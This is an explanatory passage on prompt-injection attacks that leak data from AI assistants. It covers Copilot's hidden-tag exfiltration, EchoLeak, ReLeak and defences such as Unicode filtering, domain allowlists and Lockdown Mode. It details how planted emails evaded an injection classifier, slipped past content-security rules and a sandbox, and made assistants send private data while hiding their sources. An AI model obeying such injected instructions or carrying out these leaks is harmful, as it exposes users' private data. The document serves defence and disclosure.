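| F3 A0 80 B7 | The third byte is 80, so subtract 80 from the last byte: B7 − 80 = 37 | 7 |

All these numbers are hexadecimal. The third byte is 81 for letters and 80 for digits, spaces and most common punctuation marks. The hidden text is "k7".

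Each hidden character takes 12 characters in the log. A six-character login code needs 72, but a 1,000-character email would need 12,000, which many web servers would reject as too long. The method therefore suits codes and short passages better than whole documents.

The user could have noticed the attack by hovering over the link, since the browser may then show the odd-looking address. But few people check every link their own company's assistant gives them.

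Rehberger also found a version that uses an email address in place of a web address. Clicking it opens a new message to the attacker, with the stolen text hidden in the recipient's address. This works only in some email programs, and the user has to send the message. He could also make the instructions take effect only when a particular person used Copilot, so a colleague who tested the same document might see nothing wrong.

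### Why this leak needed a click

In 2023, Rehberger reported that Bing Chat, the predecessor of Copilot, automatically loaded images from outside servers, which gave attackers an easier way to leak data. Microsoft fixed this, so the 2024 attack relied on a link instead. Copilot displayed the link in its own chat window, where nothing fetched it for a preview.

Rehberger recommended three changes. Preventing Copilot from producing tag characters would have made the stolen text visible or forced the attacker to use another encoding, but the link would still have worked. Requiring approval for searches would have limited the theft to material already in the context. Not showing links to outside sites would have stopped the attack, because the user would have had no link to click.

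Microsoft seems to have chosen the last of these. By July 2024, Rehberger's demonstrations had stopped working and Copilot no longer seemed to display such links. Microsoft did not answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw. A planted document could still influence what Copilot wrote.

### EchoLeak: an email written to be found

Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, a way to get data out of the same product without a click. An outsider only had to email the victim and wait for the victim to ask Copilot a question. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

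A person who opened the email could have read every word, because the attack did not need invisible characters. Microsoft used a classifier to detect messages that tried to give Copilot orders, so Aim Labs wrote the instructions as though they were for the human recipient. The email never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

The email also had to reach the model. Copilot searches for material that seems relevant to the user's question and adds only what it finds to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The attacker therefore had to write an email that would seem relevant to a question they couldn't see.

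Ravia explains the solution by assuming that Copilot's search works like many others, which split long texts into chunks and convert each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chunks with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the search returns the chunks closest to the user's question. A short email about one subject would match few questions.

Aim Labs wrote one very long email with many sections. It presented each section as a complete guide to an everyday office subject, such as training new employees or taking leave, and put the same instructions in each. Copilot found the email when users asked about various subjects. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" but doesn't report how often it worked.

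The team had also considered a less obvious method, repeating the instructions with a few characters changed, such as a 5 for an s. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than that when compared with each other. Altered copies could therefore match very different questions, and a language model could probably still interpret them all. Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it kept to the simpler design.

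Once the email was in the context, Copilot received its instruction to select the most sensitive information there. This could come from the earlier conversation or from anything Copilot had retrieved to answer the user's question, including emails, files and Teams chats. What EchoLeak exposed therefore depended partly on that question, whereas Rehberger's attack had made Copilot search for a chosen email. A question about a planned merger, for example, would have been far more useful to an attacker than a routine one.

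### How a trusted Teams address let the data out

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation in which punctuation marks create links, images and headings. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites when they were written in the usual form, with the address directly after the link's label. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by name. The filter did not remove links in this form, so Aim Labs could make Copilot show a link containing private data.

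At that stage, the user still had to click the link, so Aim Labs replaced it with an image in the same notation. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer.

A Content Security Policy also protected Copilot's page. This is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, and it can list the places from which the browser may load images. Copilot's list did not include unknown outside servers, so the browser would refuse to load the attacker's image.

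The list included many Microsoft sites, so Aim Labs searched them for one that would contact an outside server on request. The team first found a suitable function in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and hosting internal websites. But the function worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, which a cautious employee might not do.

A server belonging to Teams had no such condition. Copilot's list allowed images from any address ending in `teams.microsoft.com`, and this server accepted a second address in its query string and fetched whatever was there. The complete leak worked as follows:

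1. The user asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material.
2. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image. The image's address named the Teams server and contained a second address, which combined the attacker's server with the private data.
3. The user's browser found the Teams server on the list and sent it the request.
4. The Teams server requested the second address, which delivered the data to the attacker.

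Ravia gives the Teams address but doesn't say what Microsoft built it for. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it an "asynchronous preview API", and preview services do fetch outside pages for users. However, nobody in this attack posted a link in Teams or saw a preview there. The browser contacted the service directly to load an image in Copilot's answer, so turning off link previews in the company's Teams settings might have made no difference.

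The route was also hard for the victim's company to detect, because its firewall would have recorded only routine encrypted traffic to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral say the user might have seen a broken image. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the email included an instruction not to mention the email itself "for compliance reasons", and Copilot left it out.

### What would have stopped EchoLeak

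If the Teams server had blocked requests to outside addresses, the image would have failed to load. The attacker could still have used the link, which the user would have had to click, or the SharePoint route. If Microsoft's filter had recognised every way of writing links and images, it would have closed all three routes. The email could still have distorted Copilot's answer, but Copilot would have had no address through which to send the data.

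Another option was to keep strangers' emails out of Copilot's context. Aim Security's own pages conflict on whether customers could have done this. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. The timing may explain the difference, since Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly introduced such options with its patches.

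Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before the public announcement, and told Aim Labs that it had affected no customers.

In 2024, Rehberger had already taken emails from the product that EchoLeak targeted, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI product in everyday use. Ravia claims more narrowly that it was the first such attack on a major AI application that needed no particular action from the user and did not limit what could leak. Willison, in a post also called *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treats it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had found in a dozen products. The individual tricks were mostly familiar, and Aim Labs' achievement was to get past four protections in a row with a single email.

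### ReLeak: new exits from Copilot

Aim Security's research team became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought the company in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team announced three more zero-click leaks in Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions.

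Two of the three leaks used automatic requests. In one, Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and the user's browser loaded the image through Bing. According to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026), Microsoft's servers then passed the data to the attacker. The leak closely resembles EchoLeak but used Bing instead of Teams. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

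The security company Varonis had also used Bing to get data out of Copilot, in an attack called SearchLeak. Unlike ReLeak, SearchLeak needed the victim to click a link on a Microsoft site, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains.

The other automatic request came from files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted email made Copilot put a link containing private data into a new document. Microsoft's servers then processed the document in the background and requested the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Slack does something similar with links in messages, but here the user has even less chance of noticing. An investigator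 who looked only at network traffic during the conversation would miss the leak.

The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to run Python code instead of an automatic fetch. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers found a way around that restriction, so the code could send data straight to their server.

Fixing any one exit would not have stopped all three leaks, because one email could direct Copilot to a browser, a document or a program. Keeping outside email out of the context would have stopped them, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September 2026, the documents on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. When the team published its findings, it knew of no customers whose data had leaked.

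## Defences on the way in and on the way out

A leak happens only if an outsider's text enters the agent's context and a request carries private data out. Developers can guard against the first step by filtering invisible characters out of the text the agent reads, and against the second by restricting the links it writes and the addresses it requests.

The filter takes little effort to add and is worth having, but it stops only instructions written in invisible characters. Controls on outgoing links matter more, because they can prevent a leak even after a model has followed an injected instruction.

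### Filtering invisible characters

The simplest filter deletes every tag character. That is often good enough, but it damages some flag emojis and misses the other invisible characters. A more careful version combines advice from Microsoft and from AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide by Amazon's cloud computing business, with the Unicode rules for each kind of character:

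1. Decode the text completely, then convert it to code points. HTML, for example, lets a writer give a character's number in ordinary digits, so a filter that runs before a program has decoded the HTML finds nothing to remove.
2. Look for tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F). Keep those that belong to a complete flag of England, Scotland or Wales, and remove or report the rest.
3. Check the neighbours of each zero-width character. Keep a joiner or non-joiner between letters of a script that uses it, such as Persian or Hindi, a joiner between emojis, and a zero width space between Thai or Khmer letters. Remove or report the others.
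4. Keep a variation selector only if it directly follows a character that has such a variant.
5. Check the result again, and repeat until a pass changes nothing.
6. Only then search the text for suspicious words or give it to the model.

Microsoft recommends this order because a search for "funding" fails if an invisible character still splits the word.

The flags are a good test of the second step, because a rule that reports every tag character raises false alarms on them, as Microsoft's first rule did. A filter that deletes the characters reduces each flag to its visible base, so a message about a rugby match between Wales and England would reach the model with two identical black flags. AWS accepts this in its sample code because so few flags depend on tag characters.

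A filter that keeps the flags has to compare each entire sequence with a list of the three flag sequences. If it checked only that a sequence followed Unicode's general form, an attacker could put a whole sentence between a black flag and CANCEL TAG, and the filter would keep it.

Developers can try a filter on a few short cases before they rely on it:

| Test text | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The flag of Wales | Unchanged |
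| "fun", U+E0020, "ding" | "funding", with a report |
| A black flag followed by a hidden sentence and CANCEL TAG | A plain black flag, with a report |
| A Persian word containing one zero width non-joiner | Unchanged |
| An English word containing 40 zero-width characters | The word alone, with a report |
| A burning heart emoji | Unchanged |

A report doesn't prove an attack, because some legitimate messages contain stray tag characters. Cleaning such a message does no harm, but blocking it could lose legitimate mail. AWS also sells a service that can block text containing tag characters, and advises customers to test it on their normal traffic first.

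### Why one pass may not be enough

AWS's reason for checking again is how some programming languages store text. Java uses 16-bit units, which can hold numbers only up to FFFF, so it stores a higher code point as two special units, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. For example, LANGUAGE TAG (U+E0001) becomes DB40 followed by DC01.

AWS tested a commonly recommended Java filter with two high surrogates followed by two low ones:

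| Stage | Stored units | How Java reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | DB40, DB40, DC01, DC01 | A stray half, LANGUAGE TAG, another stray half |
| After one pass | DB40, DC01 | LANGUAGE TAG |
| After a second pass | None | Nothing |

When the filter removed the pair in the middle, the two stray halves joined to form the same character again. A longer text could contain a whole message arranged like this.

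AWS's corrected version repeats the filtering until the text stops changing. It also deletes stray surrogates, which would be enough by itself because no halves would remain to form a new pair. The repetition adds little work and still protects against mistakes elsewhere in the filter.

Python doesn't join stray halves in this way, so AWS's Python version needs only one pass. It still deletes stray halves, because many models can reconstruct a character from two neighbouring ones. An attacker could separate the halves with other characters and tell the model to ignore those characters, but AWS notes that the text would then no longer be invisible.

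Developers should not copy the Java code unchanged. It checks for surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes some legitimate characters, including rare Chinese ones between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF.

### Where the filter has to sit

In an example from AWS, an email assistant receives a message with a hidden instruction to delete the whole inbox. The user types only "Please summarize emails". A filter on the user's messages would miss the hidden instruction, because it arrives later, when the assistant's software adds the email to the context.

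The filter therefore has to cover tool results, files, rules and skill files, and tool descriptions as well as the user's input. The safest place for it is the code that assembles the context, since all this text passes through there. If developers add a separate filter to each tool, a new tool can easily go without one.

The same filter is useful on the model's output, since Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used tag characters to carry stolen text out. People who review a file or approve a tool should also see any hidden characters the filter finds, because removing the characters silently protects the model but leaves the reviewer unaware of the attack.

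White text and hidden HTML need another check. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text a person would see, which leaves out white text and invisible characters. Microsoft uses this to detect phishing, but a developer could prepare text for an assistant the same way. This would require extra processing, and OCR occasionally misreads words.

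### Readable instructions still get through

No character filter can remove an instruction written in ordinary letters. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such instructions can do. They built an agent on a small open model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and asked it to summarise web pages. Each page contained an instruction in plain English to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. The instruction was in the page's title, description, main text or link text.

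The agent sent data in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final reply looked harmless, so checking only the reply would have missed them. The agent never contacted the attacker's server when given 120 ordinary pages.

The researchers then tried several defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---:|
| None | 100% |
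| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| System instructions to ignore commands in web content | 67% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| A list of allowed domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the model tried to send the secret in every run, but ordinary software blocked every request. The blocking doesn't depend on how well the model rejects malicious instructions.

The other rates are weak evidence about current products because the model was small, its system instructions were minimal and the secret was already in its context. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models could do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. But leading models resisted the great majority of attacks in the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, which suggests the opposite.

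Two filters that searched outgoing addresses for signs of a secret also let no secrets out, but those results are harder to interpret. One searched for words such as "password", and the other for long strings that looked random. Neither should have affected how often the model tried to send data, yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with the first and to zero with the second. The researchers suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings when something was monitoring them, but they do not explain how it could have known about the monitoring. The second filter also ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would have missed the four-character pieces in which the model sent a key in a different part of the study.

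### Turning off link previews

Slack lets software decide, for each message it posts, whether Slack should preview the links. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* defines two settings. `unfurl_links` covers pages that are mainly text, and `unfurl_media` covers images, video and audio. To stop Slack from requesting the link at all, a developer has to turn off both:

```
"unfurl_links": false,
"unfurl_media": false
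```

If a developer turns off only one setting, Slack will presumably still request the address to learn which setting applies, and that request will include the query string. Slack's developer guide tells developers to set both to false to prevent the crawl. The guide is inconsistent about the default for text pages, so developers should set both explicitly.

The settings apply to one message at a time, so every function that posts has to include them. Rehberger published the change for Slack apps in Embrace The Red in 2024. The fix he later proposed for Anthropic's Slack MCP server adds the same two lines to the function that posts messages and the one that posts replies, according to Embrace The Red's advisory. The lines belong in the server's own code because, if the model could choose the settings, an injected instruction could tell it to turn previews back on.

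Turning off link previews for the agent's own messages is probably the best first step for anyone whose agent posts to Slack. It takes two lines of code, and links that people post still unfurl. A member's personal preference to hide previews is not a substitute.

OpenClaw, the agent that leaked data through Telegram in PromptArmor's test, has a similar setting. PromptArmor tells users to add `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section under "channels" in `openclaw.json`. In August 2026, six months after the test, the *Telegram* page of OpenClaw's manual still listed previews as on by default. The manual describes the setting as disabling "automatic entity detection for rich text", which may not prevent every preview. Users of newer versions should therefore test it with a link to a server they control.

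The default on Slack is safer. OpenClaw's *Slack* lists `unfurlLinks` as off unless the user turns it on. `unfurlMedia` is a separate setting with no stated default, so a cautious user should turn it off explicitly. Someone running the same agent on both apps could easily assume that one app's protection applies to the other.

PromptArmor would like chat apps to offer preview settings for individual chats and channels. An administrator could then turn off previews wherever an agent posts, without relying on the agent's developer to do it.

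None of these settings removes the link, so the data can still leak if someone clicks it.

### Allowed domains and limits on network access

A list of allowed domains restricts an agent to servers its developer has approved. Before each request, the agent's software checks the server's name against the list and refuses the request if the name isn't there. Lan and colleagues used strict matching, so approving `example.com` did not approve other names that end in it. Looser matching is convenient, but it also approves any forgotten or badly protected server under the same domain.

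A domain list works only if it covers the machine that makes the request. A company firewall, a domain list for the agent's web tool and a closed environment for the agent's code would each stop the agent from contacting the attacker directly, but all three fail when Slack's own server fetches the link.

Three measures still work when the platform fetches the link. The developer can turn off previews, remove links from the agent's messages, or check every address in a message against the allowed list before posting it. The last option keeps useful links, such as those to the company's own documents, but the check has to recognise every way of writing a link, or it will fail as Microsoft's filter did against EchoLeak.

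Approved servers can also pass data to an attacker. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to an address given in the query string, so a request to a trusted domain can end at the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues add that attackers may take over a trusted site or an abandoned part of one. EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks got past a list of allowed domains by using Microsoft services that fetched outside addresses on request. Before adding a domain, a developer should find out whether it redirects, whether it fetches other pages, and whether strangers can read what the agent posts there.

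Removing all network access is stricter than any list and suits an agent that only works on local files. But the isolation can have gaps. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an isolated environment that had an unnoticed route to the internet. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI closed the route on 20 February, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

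### OpenAI's rule for exact addresses

General assistants such as ChatGPT have to open pages all over the web, so a short list of allowed domains would block too much. In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule that checks the whole address instead of just the domain. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web.

The crawler works like a search engine's and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so any address in its index almost certainly contains no private data added by the agent. An address that the agent has just assembled from a user's email won't be in the index.

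These made-up addresses show how the rule differs from a domain list that allows `news.example`:

| Address | Domain list | Exact-address rule |
|---|---|---|
| `news.example/harbour-bridge-reopens` | Passes | Passes, if the crawler has recorded it |
| `news.example/search?q=dentist+on+tuesday` | Passes | Fails |
| `collector.example/collect?note=dentist+on+tuesday` | Fails | Fails |

The middle address shows the advantage. The site is reputable, but the query string would send its owner something from the user's conversation. Nobody has published that exact address, so the rule blocks the request.

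When an address fails the check, ChatGPT either tries a different website or shows the user the address with a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. Some harmless addresses will fail too, such as a page published a minute ago or a private link that the crawler could never find.

Rehberger discusses OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He had reported automatic leaks from ChatGPT in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first address check that December. He found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps at one time lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

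According to Rehberger, an address that the user types also counts as safe for that conversation. This rule makes sense when the user chose the address and knows what it contains, but it gives less protection to someone who pastes an address from an attacker's message without reading it.

Both the paper and Rehberger acknowledge that small leaks remain possible. If an attacker owns several public pages that the crawler has recorded, the agent's choice of page can reveal information about the user. One visit could answer a yes-or-no question, which might be serious if it concerned an illness or a planned merger. Leaking a long document this way would take many visits. Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a conversation, either of which would slow an attacker further.

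He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may release a feature without it. The rule applies to requests that OpenAI's own systems make, so if an agent posts a new address to Slack, Slack will fetch it without consulting OpenAI's index, unless the agent's software checks the message first. Smaller developers would find the rule hard to copy, because few of them have a web index.

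### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting for people and organisations with especially sensitive data. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists what it changes in ChatGPT:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
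| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | The user cannot give it network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them, but the user can upload them |

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An injected instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Lockdown Mode restricts the ability to send data out, one of the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta.

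Willison (2026) approves of the design because the limits are deterministic, so ordinary software applies them the same way every time. They don't depend on an AI system recognising an attack, and a cleverly worded message can't stop them from blocking a request. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect users against a determined attacker, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer the mode.

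Lockdown Mode does not change network access in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and it does not affect memory or conversation sharing in ChatGPT. On personal accounts, it blocks connected apps from having live access or making changes when either would conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't switch off every app, and administrators decide which ones stay available.

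OpenAI advises these administrators to avoid apps that can write to places an attacker might be able to read. It considers writing less risky if only trusted people can see the result. A private Slack channel with link previews on doesn't meet that condition, even if all its members are trusted, so an administrator has to check what the receiving service does with a message as well as who can read it.

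OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. A flaw in ChatGPT's web page previews let data leak despite the mode until OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (5 November 2026).

### Asking the user first

A request for permission can stop a leak only if the user reads it and can recognise the problem.

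People who see the same request dozens of times a day soon approve it without reading. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to rely on strict lists of trusted sites, whose frequent false alarms train users to click through. Lan and colleagues also object that users often can't judge a request even when they read it. An injected instruction can describe a leak as a connection test or a security check, and few users know whether their agent needs one.

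Asking users to confirm an action works better when the requests are rare and specific. OpenAI's rule lets known public addresses through without asking, so a warning is more likely to deserve attention. Each request should show the full destination and the exact data that would be sent, in readable form, and reveal any invisible characters. For Slack messages, the user has to see all this before the agent posts.

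Some decisions are better not left to the user. In Lockdown Mode, nobody can approve network access for code in Canvas, so an attacker can't trick the user into allowing it. But users with personal accounts can turn off the whole mode for a single chat, and someone annoyed by a blocked feature may do that just when they need the protection.

User approval is most useful for actions that are both unusual and hard to reverse, such as sending a file to a new recipient. For routine posts to Slack, turning off link previews protects users without requiring them to approve each post.

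### The measures compared

The table shows where each measure breaks the chain from a planted instruction to an outside server:

| Measure | Step it breaks | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for invisible characters | Hidden text reaches the model | Careful rules for flags, emojis and scripts such as Persian | Readable instructions, white text and hidden HTML |
| Warnings in the system instructions | The model obeys text from outside | Almost none | Many attacks on weak models and some on strong ones |
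| Previews off for the agent's messages | The chat platform requests the link | No preview cards on those messages | Clicks on the link, and other ways for data to leave |
| List of allowed domains | A request reaches an unapproved server | Upkeep, and blocked sites that the user needs | Trusted sites that redirect or fetch, and platform previews if nobody checks the message |
| No network access | The agent contacts a server directly | No live information | Gaps in the barrier, and requests by connected services |
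| OpenAI's exact-address rule | The agent loads an address containing new private data | A large web index, and warnings for some harmless pages | Small leaks through the choice of page, and requests by other companies' servers |
| Lockdown Mode | Data leaves through ChatGPT's web features | Several features off and older search results | Codex, permitted apps and undiscovered flaws |
| Confirmation by the user | The agent acts without permission | Interruptions | Approvals given from habit or under a false explanation |

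## Reporting a flaw when vendors disagree that it is one

Someone who discovers a leak like the ones in Slack and Copilot has to decide whom to tell first. Publishing at once warns users, but it also shows attackers an unpatched flaw. If the finder tells only the vendor, users stay exposed without knowing it until the vendor fixes the flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on when to publish it.

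Prompt injection went through this process before it had its name. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the discovery to a team at the company Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI as "command injection" in May 2022 and went public later that year.

### From private report to public advisory

The rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, show how disclosure works in practice. This example follows the policy that Anthropic adopted on 7 May 2026:

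1. The finder looks for the vendor's reporting channel. Some companies publish a file called security.txt for this purpose. The one from Anthropic points to a form on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.
2. The finder sends a private report with steps that reproduce the flaw. Anthropic wants a working demonstration, but it forbids finders to attack other people's accounts or keep any data they obtain.
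3. The vendor triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, new and within the programme's scope. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and pays only the first person to report a flaw.
4. The vendor repairs the flaw or refuses to.
5. The two sides agree on a publication date. Anthropic asks finders to tell nobody else until it has confirmed in writing that they may.
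6. The vendor, the finder or both publish an advisory, which tells users what an attacker could do and how to protect themselves.

Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against people who follow these rules in good faith. Finders need this "safe harbour" because demonstrating a data leak can look a lot like a real attack.

The process works best when both the finder and the vendor want a repair. A vendor that sees no flaw has nothing to repair, so the finder has no obvious date to publish. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline of its own after which a finder may publish anyway, though Anthropic also tells finders to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

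Rehberger had difficulty even submitting his report of the hidden-text flaw in Amazon Q. AWS had no public bug bounty, so he emailed an address on the project's GitHub page. According to Embrace The Red, AWS then sent him to its HackerOne programme, which did not cover its AI products, and he waited a few more days for AWS to add them.

### When several companies own part of the flaw

The leak through Anthropic's Slack server had three parts, each with its own possible repair:

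| Part of the leak | Who can change it | Possible repair | Reason to leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys text in a source file | Anthropic | More training, or a filter for hidden characters | Neither stops every injection |
| The MCP server posts links with previews on | Anthropic, or anyone who runs a copy | Two lines of code | Nobody maintains the original |
| Slack requests every link | Slack | Preview settings for each channel | Developers can already turn previews off |

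Each owner can truthfully reply that its part works as designed. A useful report therefore shows the whole chain and specifies one change for each owner to make.

The finder may also have to send several reports and coordinate their publication dates, since the first advisory could expose the other products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers only the company's own systems and refers finders to the owners of any others. The bounty policy lets finders report similar flaws to other organisations, but Anthropic also asks them not to reveal the flaw in its own product. A finder who can't explain Slack's part without describing Anthropic's should ask Anthropic for permission first.

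A change to the model can also make a demonstration stop working even if the application hasn't changed. Rehberger's altered skill file worked on Claude Code in early February 2026 and failed consistently by 10 February. Someone triaging a report about the file that week could have concluded that the report was false. Reports about agents should therefore give the model version, the date and the number of attempts.

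### The Slack server: reported, archived, never repaired

Rehberger reported the Slack leak to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later, Anthropic archived the server's code, which left it available to read and download but ended maintenance. Embrace The Red says it is unclear whether the two events were connected. Anthropic retired many of its sample servers around that time, so it may have been a coincidence.

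Anthropic had no plan to fix vulnerabilities in the retired servers. After further discussion, it told Rehberger that it was content for him to publish, and his advisory appeared in June.

Nothing in Rehberger's account suggests that Anthropic disputed the leak. But the code no longer had a maintainer, so only the people running copies could fix it, and they first had to learn about the problem. Rehberger addressed the advisory to them and to operators of "MCP stores", which offer servers for others to install. He also recommended choosing a server made by the company whose product it connects to, because that company is more likely to keep fixing it.

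### What vendors said about hidden characters

The agent in the Slack demonstration also obeyed invisible text, and vendors disagree about whether that is a flaw. In August 2025, Embrace The Red reported that Rehberger had told all the major model makers about this behaviour, most of them at least 16 months earlier, but that only OpenAI seemed to have acted.

The reports with known dates had very different results:

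| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini models | 22 February 2024 | Accepted the report as a valid bug | No repair by August 2025 |
| Google Jules | 26 May 2025 | Asked to see Rehberger's article before publication | No repair by 15 August 2025 |
| Sourcegraph's Amp | 14 June 2025 | Dealt with it quickly | Amp now cleans its input |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Added AI products to its reporting programme | AWS called it resolved on 8 August 2025 |
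| Google Gemini, reported by FireTail | 18 September 2025 | Refused the report as social engineering | No repair planned |

Sourcegraph and AWS, the two companies that fixed the problem, were both building applications on models they could not retrain. AWS later described protections against hidden characters as "fundamental components for critical generative AI applications rather than optional additions".

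Google's answers are hard to reconcile. Embrace The Red says that Google accepted the 2024 report and passed it to the product team. Nineteen months later, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*, the security company FireTail reported that Gemini still read hidden text. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* says Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

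Social engineering means tricking a person, and FireTail's main example partly fits that description. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher vict0ni describes a calendar invitation that displayed the title "Meeting" but that Gemini read out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link. The harm depends on the user believing Gemini, but the user did not have to accept the invitation or open a suspicious message, and the calendar showed nothing odd.

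Google's description fits Jules much less well, because Rehberger's report had shown that hidden text could make an agent change and run code without anyone believing a false statement.

Google's position seems to have changed little since. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 was "exceptional" at reading invisible instructions and that Google's new code editor, Antigravity, followed them. Newer Gemini models still followed hidden instructions in Aiersilan and colleagues' tests in August 2026, so Google had probably not added a filter to its API by then.

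Google has applied the same reasoning to other tricks. The security company LayerX showed that a custom font could make a page look different to a person than to an AI assistant. SC Media reported that Google and many other vendors called the problem out of scope because it relied on social engineering. Microsoft was the only vendor that began fixing it.

According to Rehberger, Anthropic does not consider it a security vulnerability when a model obeys hidden characters, and in August 2025 he knew of no plan to change it. But some of Anthropic's products have since changed. Embrace The Red noted the new refusals in Claude Code, and in tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 later warned a user about hidden text.

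Anthropic has also fixed flaws in its own software that kept the user from reading an instruction. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that filled Claude's chat box with text containing invisible HTML tags. The user saw a normal request, but pressing Enter also sent the hidden part. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a link that made the Claude Desktop app act on instructions before the user could read them. In both cases, Anthropic could correct ordinary software without changing how the model interprets text. The company may use this distinction to decide what counts as a flaw, although it makes little difference to a user who never saw the instruction.

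FireTail found that Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were among the products that remove tag characters, but Rehberger made Claude Code and Amazon Q, which uses Claude, obey hidden text the same summer. FireTail may have tested a product with a filter that the others lacked. A claim that Claude is safe or vulnerable is too vague to be useful unless it gives the product and the date.

### Whose job is it to remove them?

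One argument for leaving the problem to applications is that readable instructions work too, as they did in Rehberger's Claude Desktop demonstration. On this view, engineers' time is better spent limiting what an agent can do with any text from a stranger.

An application's developer also knows more about the text than the model maker does, such as which parts came from outsiders and whether users write in Persian, which legitimately uses some invisible characters. A security analyst may want the model to process hidden text. If the API deleted the invisible characters from a suspicious email first, the model could classify the email as harmless.

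A filter in the API can also give developers false confidence. In Graves's experiment, GPT-5.2 ignored nearly all instructions in tag characters but followed many in zero-width characters, so developers who assumed that OpenAI had dealt with hidden text would have been wrong.

The case for repairing the model or its API begins with the limits of human review. Vendors tell people to read a skill before installing it, check a tool's description and examine code before accepting it, but none of this helps if the instruction is invisible. Embrace The Red's *MCP* makes the same point about tool descriptions in Claude Desktop. This is also the best reply to the argument that readable instructions may fool the model just as often, since a reviewer has a chance to catch the readable ones first.

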